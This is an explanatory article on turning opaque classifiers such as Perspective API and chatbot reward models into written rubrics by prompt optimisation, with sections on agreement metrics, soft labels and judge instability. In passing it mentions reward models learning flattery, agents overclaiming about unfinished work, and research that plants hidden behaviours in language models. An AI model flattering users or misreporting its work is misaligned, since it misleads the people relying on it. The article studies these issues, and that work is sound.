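# Turning a classifier into a written rubric by prompt optimisation

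## What it means to turn a classifier into a written rubric

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or the better or worse of two answers. Most classifiers now in use learned to do this from examples, and they store what they learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule. Turning such a classifier into a written rubric means searching for a text that makes a language model sort the same cases the same way. People can then read the text, disagree with it and change it.

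Perspective API is a classifier of this kind. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered it free since 2017. A website sends in a comment, receives a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, and hides or holds back the comment if it scores above a threshold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

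A moderator who asked what rule the model applied would get no good answer. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people out of the discussion. The sentence is none of those things. The people who labelled the training comments followed a looser instruction, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people out. Jigsaw did not document who these people were. Its published documentation also omits that the model read only the first 501 characters of any comment. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flags African-American English too often, but because of these omissions nobody outside Jigsaw can establish why.

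Some newer moderation systems start from a written rule instead. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two openly available moderation models, take a written policy as input along with the text they check. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's written rules. Such a system can misapply a rule, but people can still read the rule. Perspective provides only its decisions, so somebody has to work out the rule from them.

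### The parts

The *target classifier* is the trained model whose decisions the rubric has to reproduce. Perspective could be one. Another common kind is a *reward model*, which AI companies use to train chatbots. People see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The company then trains a model to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score high, so any quirk in the scores carries over into the chatbot's answers. According to *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, an OpenAI post by Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), reward models learn from millions of such choices and can pick up flattery and superficial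 style.

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for judging cases, and the criteria may have weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the result as a weighted sum, in which the score for each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, is multiplied by that criterion's weight. A rubric needs a *judge*, a language model with fixed parameters that reads the rubric and a case and gives a decision. Many judges first write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*.

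*Prompt optimisation* is the automatic search for the instruction text, here the rubric, that gives the judge the best score on some measure. In many versions, a second language model, the *optimiser model*, is given the judge's errors and proposes new wording. If the search for Perspective's rubric starts from "flag insults and threats", the judge might let "I am a gay man" through while Perspective flags it. The optimiser model could then add "flag comments that mention a sexual orientation, even neutrally", and the judge would match Perspective more often. No publisher would put that line in a moderation policy, but it would be the most useful line in the rubric because it describes a fault in Perspective.

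### A copy made of text

Engineers have long used distillation to copy one model into another. Usually, a large model (the teacher) labels many cases, and engineers train a small model (the student) to give the same outputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, use distillation as one stage of eXTC, a text classifier. Their teacher writes reasoning and a label for each document, they keep the cases where the label is correct, and a student with 4 billion weights learns to produce both. The student takes less compute to run, but its weights are as unreadable as the teacher's.

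When the copy is a text, no weights change, so all the learning has to go into the wording of the rubric. The copy is then the rubric together with the judge, the language model that applies it. The judge can already identify insults fairly well, so the one-line rubric "flag toxic comments" might get it to agree with Perspective on a large share of comments, but a reader of that line would learn nothing about Perspective. A different judge may also make different decisions from the same rubric. Finally, a rubric can only include what can be put into words, and a classifier may have learned something that can't be.

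### A good copy repeats the mistakes

Much of the work on learned rulebooks aims instead to predict human labels or real outcomes as well as possible. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, for example, the rulebook is used to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient will be readmitted. One learned rule predicts readmission when a cancer patient goes home with the disease still unstable, but makes an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. The labels record whether patients were actually readmitted, so the rulebook is not trained to reproduce any mistakes an older hospital model made on such patients.

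A rubric meant to show what a classifier does should reproduce the classifier's mistakes. For example, the toxicity classifier Perspective flags the sentence "I am a gay man". A rubric that allows this sentence is a better moderation policy than Perspective's, but a less accurate description of Perspective.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) already measured a decision tree's accuracy separately from its fidelity to the neural network it was extracted from. The paper's algorithm, TREPAN, turns a trained network into a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. At every branch, it considers at least 1,000 cases, generating new ones where there is too little training data, and labels each case with the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. It first expands the branch where doing so could most increase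 the tree's agreement with the network. In these experiments, it stopped at 15 tests to keep the tree readable. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the tree gets right, and fidelity, now mostly called *agreement* in this field, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the network.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Agreement of tree and network | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
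|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the 1996 paper. The calculation assumes that each task has two possible answers, so exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. On the promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), they disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is 3.0 percentage points more accurate. So only the tree is right on about 5.7% of cases, and only the network on about 8.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, but the tree repeats its error on only about 3.7% of all cases.

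The heart tree repeats nine in ten of its network's mistakes and the promoter tree only four in ten, so the heart tree is a much closer copy. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, because each tree scores about three points below its network. Agreement shows it but makes it look small, because a tree and its network both get most cases right. For anyone reading a rubric to find a classifier's faults, the share of mistakes repeated, in the last column, matters more than the other measures.

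It can be useful to pursue both goals together. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained one transparent model to mimic a black box's scores and another on the actual outcomes, then looked for insight in the differences between the two. One of the black boxes they studied was COMPAS, which rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If a rule appears only in the mimic, the outcomes do not support it.

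Explaining a single decision is different from writing a rubric, which has to apply to every case. *ReasonX* (2026) illustrates the difference with two ways of fitting a small decision tree to an opaque model. For a global explanation, the tree learns from the model's answers on the whole data set. For a local one, a program generates variations on one case, the model labels them, and the resulting tree holds only for that case. A user whose comment was removed may only want a local explanation. But the user can't predict what will happen to the next comment from a local reason such as "it mentions an identity", and the reason can't be tested on other cases.

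The judge's chain of thought describes how the judge reached its decision, so it is misleading as an explanation of Perspective's score. Perspective produces no written reasoning, and even if the judge flags the same comment, the judge's stated reason may not be what Perspective's score depended on.

### Earlier attempts

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of an opaque one. TREPAN's trees are early examples. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates for clinical risk models using only queries and calculations, typically in 16 minutes. Its surrogates were more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of 32 models, and least faithful for the neural networks.

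A surrogate for a clinical model can refer to inputs such as age or blood pressure by name. A comment or a chatbot's answer has no such inputs, so *Learning to Explain* (2025) builds its surrogate for a language model's classifications out of typical example sentences. A rubric instead relies on the judge to recognise a quality like "condescending" in the text, without anyone having defined it in numbers.

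An extracted rule can pick out the same cases as the rule a model actually follows and still be a different rule, and a rubric can fail in the same way. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) plants known rules in the behaviour of language models and checks whether extraction methods recover them. It scores recovery of the planted rule separately from agreement on cases. For example, "flag comments about sexual orientation" and "flag comments with the word *gay*" will agree on most comments, and only altered cases will show the difference. A *faithful rubric*, as the term is used here, therefore has to match the classifier on new and deliberately altered cases, and for the same features.

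The idea of learning a text because it improves predictions comes from AI safety research, where it is called *imitative generalisation*. Paul Christiano proposed it, and Filan (2021) discussed it with Beth Barnes on the podcast AXRP. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". People would find that rule silly and prefer "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", though both rules fit the photographs equally well. Imitative generalisation searches for the text that maximises the sum of two log probabilities: how plausible people find the text before they see the data, and how well people predict the labels when given the text. People then use the chosen text to label new photographs, including those of huskies on grass.

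The plausibility term becomes a problem when the goal is to copy a classifier. If the target classifier is the network that learned the snow rule, a faithful rubric has to mention snow. The term is meant to exclude silly rules, so it would exclude the rule an auditor is looking for. Removing it from the formula may not be enough, because the optimiser model was trained on an enormous number of sensible human texts. It may well propose sensible criteria first, and keep proposing them, even when the classifier is not sensible.

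*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in a form close to the one used now. An ordinary model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the case and θ is the weights that training adjusts. In verbalized machine learning, f is a fixed language model and θ is its prompt. Training searches for the θ that brings f(x; θ) closest to the correct answers y while remaining readable language. Nobody can usefully compute a gradient for this search, so an optimiser model receives the current prompt and a batch of cases, with the answers given and the correct answers, and writes the next prompt.

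In one experiment, the data came from the line y = 3x + 4 with noise added, and the first prompt described the task only as predicting one number from another. After the first batch, the optimiser model wrote that the relation looked linear. It then mostly adjusted the slope, and by step 15 the prompt described a line close to the true one. Other runs went less well. On a task with two clusters of points, the first update found a perfect dividing line, but the optimiser model kept adding detail until the prompt contained a deep decision tree. A run on a curved relation got stuck on a straight line.

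These tests were small, with fewer than 200 training examples each and mostly two numbers per case, and the main model was Llama-3 70B, which is now old. They show that the loop can work, but little about how well it works on chat answers. All the labels were true labels, whereas to copy a classifier one replaces y with the classifier's output and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. When Xiao and colleagues ran a more generic prompt optimiser on the same kind of data, it produced vague descriptions of the task. The same problem can arise when copying a classifier, since searching for a prompt that scores well doesn't necessarily produce an informative one.

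### What people want from it

The first reason to turn a classifier into a written rubric is to find preferences that nobody meant to teach it. This is urgent for a reward model, because the chatbot will then be trained to score well on it. Finding such preferences is the main purpose of OpenAI's ARGO (Sodhi and colleagues), which trains a model to write rubrics that match a reward model.

People also want to compare classifiers. Sodhi and colleagues extracted rubrics from two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The two groups had also seen different questions and answers, so the rubrics reflect that difference as well as the difference in preferences. Two versions of a single classifier would make a cleaner comparison. Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without announcing every update.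 When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. A rubric for each version might have shown the researchers what had changed.

People also hope to change a criterion without retraining anything, though of everything they want from the method, this has the least evidence. If they delete the rubric's line about sexual orientation, the judge should stop flagging those comments. Perspective would still flag them, so the edit helps only if the judge replaces the classifier. For reward models, the test that matters is whether a chatbot trained against the edited rubric behaves better, and Sodhi and colleagues leave that open.

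Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so someone could still search for a rubric that reproduces those scores. But after the shutdown, nobody will be able to send Perspective "I am a tall man" and see whether the score drops.

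## Choosing the labels and measuring agreement

Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores covers far more texts than a search for a rubric can use. Anyone with access to the classifier can label as many cases as they like. The main expense is the judge, since comparing 50 versions of a rubric on 1,000 comments takes 50,000 judge calls. It therefore makes sense to score a large pool with the classifier first, then carefully pick a small set of cases.

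### Picking the cases

A purely random sample wastes most of those judge calls. Nearly any rubric will pass a friendly comment and flag a string of slurs, so such comments don't help in choosing between rubrics. Flagged cases may also be scarce. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier, reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts contain about four cases of self-harm, too few to work out a classifier's rule.

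The team therefore drew cases for human labelling from three sources: a random sample, texts that scored above a threshold, and texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. For rare categories, this kind of selection captured up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling. The team wanted to improve a classifier, but the same mix also suits copying one. The random cases show how the rubric does on ordinary comments, the high-scoring cases show what the classifier flags, and the uncertain cases show where it separates acceptable comments from undesired ones. If a website hides comments that score above 0.8, the uncertain cases to collect are those that score around 0.8.

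Even this mix can miss a classifier's strangest errors, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. One way to find these errors is to run the judge on a large pool of comments with a one-line rubric, such as "flag toxic comments", and keep those where the judge disagrees with a confident classifier, which would include "I am a gay man".

With a reward model, neither label is rare, because swapping the two answers swaps the label. Some kinds of question can still be rare, such as those a chatbot should refuse, and they need oversampling too. The cases near the threshold are pairs whose answers get almost equal scores.

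Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024), in *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, give some evidence that difficult cases lead to better wording. One task was to detect spoilers in film reviews. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the reviews using a long prompt that the optimiser model never saw, which counted even a veiled hint about the plot as a spoiler. The search started from a one-line question asking whether the review contained a spoiler. At each step, a language model invented new borderline reviews, and the optimiser model revised the prompt based on the judge's errors on them. The final prompt included the rule about indirect hints. A rival method, trained on ordinary reviews, mostly reworded the opening question. The two methods differed in other ways too, but Levi and colleagues' system also did worse on this task without the invented reviews.

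This is closer to copying a classifier than most work on prompts is, because the labels came from a model. It is also easier than copying a trained classifier. The model used a written prompt to produce the labels, so at least one text that reproduces them must exist, whereas there may be no such text for a trained classifier.

Cases can also be chosen by how similar they are to one another. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) groups cases by meaning, takes representatives from each group, and adds the cases least like one another. Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* that a well-chosen subset can produce better prompts than a random one. Their tasks were maths and science questions with known answers, so the size of the benefit may differ for moderation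 or chat.

### Three separate sets

The chosen cases then have to be divided into three sets. The optimiser model rewrites the rubric based on the judge's mistakes on the first set. The second, usually called the validation set, is for choosing between versions of the rubric. The third is for the final test and has to stay untouched until then, because the validation score of a version chosen from many is partly due to luck.

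The documentation of DSPy, a software library for prompt optimisation, suggests putting 20% of the non-test cases in the rewriting set and 80% in the validation set, and notes that people training neural networks often do the opposite. DSPy probably suggests this split because an optimiser model reads only a few mistakes at a time, whereas choosing between versions requires a precise measurement. If the true agreement is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points when measured on 100 cases and 1.3 points on 1,000.

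DSPy's developers say that even 30 examples can be valuable, but they recommend at least 300. With 300 examples, the validation set has 240 and the standard error is about 2.6 points. Those 240 examples are enough to reject a bad rubric but often too few to choose between two good ones, although testing both on the same examples helps somewhat.

Near-duplicates belong in the same set. If "I am a gay man" is in the rewriting set and "I'm a gay man" is in the final test, the test partly measures whether the optimiser model copied an example into the rubric.

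### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments. A rubric that flags nothing agrees with it on 900 of them, or 90%. A second rubric also flags 100 comments, 60 of them the same ones. It misses 40 and flags 40 that the classifier doesn't, so it agrees on 920, or 92%. The second rubric catches more than half of what the classifier flags, but its agreement is only two percentage points higher.

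Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the judge and the classifier each flagged comments at their usual rate but chose them independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Here both flag 10% of comments, so c is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. For the rubric that flags nothing, c is 0.90 and kappa is zero. Chance agreement rises quickly as one label becomes more common. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculate in *Rating Roulette* that it reaches 90.5% when one of two labels covers 95% of cases.

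Two other measures give the classes equal weight, however rare one of them is. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of the classifier's flagged comments that the judge also flags and the share of its unflagged comments that the judge also leaves unflagged. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is twice the number of comments that both the judge and the classifier put in that class, divided by the number the judge puts there plus the number the classifier puts there.

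The table adds a rubric that flags too much. It catches 90 of the classifier's 100 comments, along with 110 others.

| Rubric | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 90% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Flags 100 comments, 60 correctly | 92% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Flags 200 comments, 90 correctly | 88% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The rubric that flags 200 comments scores worse than one that flags nothing on raw agreement, but it scores best on balanced accuracy, because its 110 false alarms are only 12% of the 900 comments the classifier didn't flag. It scores slightly below the rubric that flags 100 on kappa and macro-F1. Which rubric is more useful depends on the reader. Someone looking for everything the classifier flags may prefer the rubric that flags too much. Reports should ideally include the four underlying counts along with kappa, so that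 readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

*Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) avoids macro-F1 because, in a small sample, a single error in a very rare class can reduce that class's score to zero. It instead weights each class by how common it is. That is reasonable when the common classes matter most. But for a rubric meant to explain what a classifier flags, the rare class is usually the important one, and collecting more cases of it is a better remedy.

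Oversampling also changes these figures. On a test set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments, the rubric that flags too much would agree on 89% of comments, and its kappa would be 0.78 instead of 0.54. Kappas from test sets with different proportions of flagged comments are therefore not comparable. To estimate agreement on ordinary comments, one can weight the agreement rates for flagged and unflagged cases by how common each group is: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 87.8% = 88%, as in the table. Cases picked for being near the threshold need similar weights.

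### Using the classifier's probabilities

A hard label contains only the classifier's decision. A reward model that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 produce the same hard label, though the first is close to indifferent. Sodhi and colleagues use the soft label in ARGO. They search for the rubric that minimises the average, over all pairs of answers, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reward model's probability p and the judge's probability q:

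KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The table below shows the divergence for a pair where the classifier's probability is 0.80, alongside the usual penalty for a hard label, −ln q, which treats the classifier as certain.

| Judge's probability | KL divergence from 0.80 | Hard-label penalty | Same decision? |
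|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.001 | Yes |

The judges at 0.60 and 0.95 have the same agreement score. The judge at 0.60 does slightly better on KL divergence, and the judge at 0.95 does much better on the hard-label penalty. The soft label therefore gives the search more information, since a change of wording that moves the judge from 0.60 to 0.75 improves the score even though no decision changes.

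In the last row, the judge at 0.999 makes the right decision but has a penalty more than three times that of the judge at 0.45, which makes the wrong one. Judges' probabilities are often this extreme. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the probabilities language models assign to their answers rise above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured format, and that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

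Written reasoning makes this worse. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges wrote their reasoning first and had committed to a verdict in prose before stating it, so the probability of the verdict word reflects little more than copying. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect on a standard set of human-labelled answer pairs. When GPT-4o ranked the pairs, the standard deviation of its answer distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found the same collapse in three newer reasoning models that rated videos.

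ARGO's judge also reasons before it decides, and Sodhi and colleagues do not describe how they get its probability. One option is to ask the judge for a number. On 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared these stated probabilities with how often the first answer won, and found an average error of 0.12, against 0.27 for the model's internal probabilities. Another option is to run the judge several times and use the share of runs that choose answer 1. If all ten runs choose it, the share is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, so one has to move the estimate away from 1, for example by adding one imaginary run for each answer. The estimate then becomes 11/12, or 0.92, and the divergence is 0.07 nats.

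The KL objective has a further weakness if the goal is a readable rubric, because it can reward lines that only change the judge's confidence. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.80 and the judge gives 0.95, a line such as "be cautious about strong verdicts" could move the judge to 0.80 and reduce the divergence to zero without naming any feature the classifier uses. Rescaling the judge's probabilities before computing the divergence, with a single correction for overconfidence fitted on the rewriting set, would remove most of the reward for such lines. It is also wise to check that kappa improves along with KL divergence.

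### The classifier's labels or people's labels

Someone copying a reward model often has two labels for each pair: the reward model's probability and a person's choice. Sodhi and colleagues trained rubrics on each, using the data from ordinary users. Held-out accuracy was about 76% with the reward model's labels and about 64% with the users' choices. If each answer wins half the time, the kappas are 0.52 and 0.28. Sodhi and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model smooths over noisy preferences. One user may pick the worse answer out of haste or personal taste, but a model fitted to many choices averages out much of that noise, and a rubric can capture the pattern that remains.

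How well the gap supports this explanation depends on which labels were used to calculate the two figures. The main text of the post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs. The comparison is in the appendix, which does not repeat this definition or state whether it applies to both figures.

One group of rubrics was probably trained on the same kind of label used in the test, and the other was not, so a gap between them is unsurprising. The gap could come from noise in the users' choices or from any consistent difference between what users chose and what the reward model learned.

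If Sodhi and colleagues instead scored each group against its own kind of label, the rubrics might be equally good. Suppose the reward model and the users disagree on 23% of pairs, and the rubric's errors are unrelated to those disagreements. A rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs will then match the users on 64% (0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23). A disagreement rate of 23% would be unremarkable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites studies in which people agreed with one another on 81% and 66% of chat comparisons.

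The smoothing explanation would have strong support only if both figures measured agreement with the users. In that case, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels would have predicted users' choices better than rubrics trained directly on those choices. Scoring both groups of rubrics against both sets of labels would settle the question without new training.

The reward model's labels are the right ones for copying a classifier, because a good copy repeats the reward model's mistakes. The 76% figure is encouraging as a measure of how much of a reward model a rubric can capture, but it is not evidence that the rubric describes what users want.

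### When the judge disagrees with itself

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge rather than the rubric, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same case with the same instructions. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero reduces but does not eliminate this variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then ran the same setup again. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts.

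The changes were concentrated near ties. When the judge had no preference in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a sharper pattern in a model that outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes, every verdict that changed was on a case whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. The judge may therefore be least stable on cases near the classifier's threshold, which are very useful for writing the rubric.

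Some judges are much more consistent than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that verdicts flipped between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and the test, with model versions fixed and temperature at zero. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 reports by AI agents eight times each. Its verdicts were unanimous on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. The judge had to decide whether an agent had admitted leaving work unfinished, which probably produces fewer near-ties than choosing between two good answers. All these studies compare a judge with itself, so none shows how closely a judge matches a classifier.

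The published figures also measure two different things. Yagubyan's flip rate for a case is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Yorke's 21.2% is the chance that two runs differ, which is higher for the same set of runs. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate f, two runs differ with probability 2f(1 − f), so a flip rate of 10% means they differ 18% of the time.

Suppose the judge's majority verdict matches the classifier on 85% of cases, and each run departs from the majority 10% of the time on every case. A single run then matches the classifier on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 78%, of cases. The judge's randomness lowers agreement by seven points, and improving the rubric's criteria would recover them only if it also made the judge more consistent. In practice the loss is often smaller, because runs tend to depart from the majority on cases where the majority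 verdict was little better than a guess. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three judges check summaries for factual errors. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

One can estimate how much agreement a particular rubric loses to randomness by running the judge ten times on each of about 200 validation cases, with any cache of earlier replies switched off. The loss is the agreement of the majority verdict minus the average agreement of the single runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns. In Yagubyan's data, which came from two small, older models choosing between deliberately well-matched answers, it took a majority of 11 runs to match the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time, though easy cases needed only three. Running every case a few times, then adding runs only where the verdicts split, reduces the total number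 of runs.

The same reruns help to judge whether a change to the rubric had any effect. When Yorke replaced the judge's general criteria with ones that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. But rerunning each version unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes on average, so the new criteria accounted for only 6.7 points. If a fifth of the verdicts change after a one-line edit to a rubric, the difference may be entirely noise.

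More repeatable verdicts are not necessarily closer to the classifier's. When Yorke's judge gave a verdict without reasoning, it changed only 5.6% of outcomes on a rerun, but it called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. If the reward model scores a pair at 0.50, a judge that picks each answer in half its runs matches it exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, even though any single run has only an even chance of matching the hard label. Such pairs should count for little in the agreement figure or be reported separately.

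## The language model that applies the rubric, and its written reasoning

Running the same judge twice changes some verdicts more or less at random. Giving the same rubric to a different judge also changes verdicts, often mostly in one direction. So the rubric and the judge together reproduce a classifier. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, write this as M(p, x) = J(p, x; r), where the judge J uses the rubric r to score an answer x to a prompt p, so changing either r or J gives a different M.

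Much of the accuracy comes from the judge itself. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred in 10,200 pairs. It was right 67.1% of the time without a rubric and 73.7% with the best rubrics, which a model wrote afresh for each question. Guessing would get 50%, so almost three quarters of the improvement over guessing came from the judge alone. Bad rubrics can make the judge less accurate. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers lowered its accuracy from 67.1% to 55.2%, and from 55.6% to 42.9% on a harder set of 350 pairs.

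These were human preferences, but the same question applies to copies of a reward model. Sodhi and colleagues report that their rubrics matched a reward model on about 76% of pairs, but they give no figure for the same judge without a rubric, so it is unclear how much of that agreement is due to the rubrics. Anyone copying a classifier should measure that baseline first, which takes a single run over the validation set.

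The judge's default behaviour also determines what the rubric leaves out. If the judge flags slurs without instruction, a line about slurs won't improve agreement with Perspective, so the search won't favour rubrics that include one. The finished rubric might then discuss neutral mentions of sexual orientation at length and never mention slurs. Such a rubric would be a good guide to where Perspective differs from the judge, but it wouldn't adequately summarise what Perspective flags.

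### One criterion, two judges

Given the criterion "flag disrespectful comments", one judge might flag "The mayor lies every time she opens her mouth" as disrespectful to the mayor, while another might allow it because it interprets "disrespectful" as referring only to the other people in the discussion. The criterion "Flag insults to anyone, including public figures who are not in the discussion" makes this disagreement much less likely.

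*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that state what the judge needs to know with criteria that rely on the judge's own knowledge. For example, a judge can easily check whether an answer attributes the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding, but it has to know the science if the criterion only asks for a scientifically accurate explanation. Four judges agreed with a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, at an average kappa of 0.72 on the first kind of criterion and 0.61 on the second. Only 59 of the 5,386 judgments were of the second kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared for all four judges.

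Specific wording doesn't make judges equally strict. Zhang and colleagues also compared five judges with human labels on 100 judgments:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B have similar agreement rates but make opposite mistakes. The annotators could see the judges' labels and reasons, which may have influenced them, but that seems unlikely to explain such a clear difference between the two models' mistakes.

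Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same kind of disagreement on a quite precise criterion. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required a clear statement that they should not. The answer argued that overriding her could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. Across 25,600 answers, pairs of judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those.

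If the judge is consistently lenient, this is fairly easy to correct, because the optimiser model can propose stricter wording until the judge flags as often as the classifier does. But the wording then partly reflects the judge's leniency. A rubric for a lenient judge might read "flag even the mildest rudeness" when the classifier's threshold is ordinary. Readers would think the classifier is harsher than it is, and a stricter judge would flag far too much with the same text. Running the finished rubric on a second judge from another company will show which lines depend on the first judge.

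### Setting up the judge

The simplest setup puts the whole rubric and the case into one call. The alternative is to make one call per criterion, as eXTC does with its rules, and a program then combines the results. With 12 criteria, comparing 50 versions of a rubric on 1,000 comments would take 600,000 calls with one call per criterion, instead of 50,000.

The extra calls make each verdict independent of the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two setups on medical conversations with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both setups on 88.7% of individual criteria, but on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Randomness explains little of the disagreement, since rerunning the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Changing only the order of the criteria also flipped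 some verdicts.

This interference does little harm if the rubric stays the same, because the search measures agreement with the interference included. It becomes a problem when somebody edits the rubric, because deleting the line about sexual orientation, for example, could change how the judge applies the line about threats.

A compromise is to use one call but have the judge score every criterion before it gives a verdict. Roy and colleagues tried this with seven rubrics and three judges, using human preferences as labels. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, accuracy rose for five of the seven rubrics, by up to 2.7 percentage points. With Kimi K2.5, the largest, accuracy rose for only one rubric, by 0.2 points, and fell by more than 1.5 points for two others.

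#### A single case or a pair

A moderation filter reads one comment at a time, so its judge should too. For a reward model, the judge can either read the two answers together or score each one separately, as the reward model does. A judge that reads both might detect that they contradict each other on a fact and check that fact, which the reward model cannot do.

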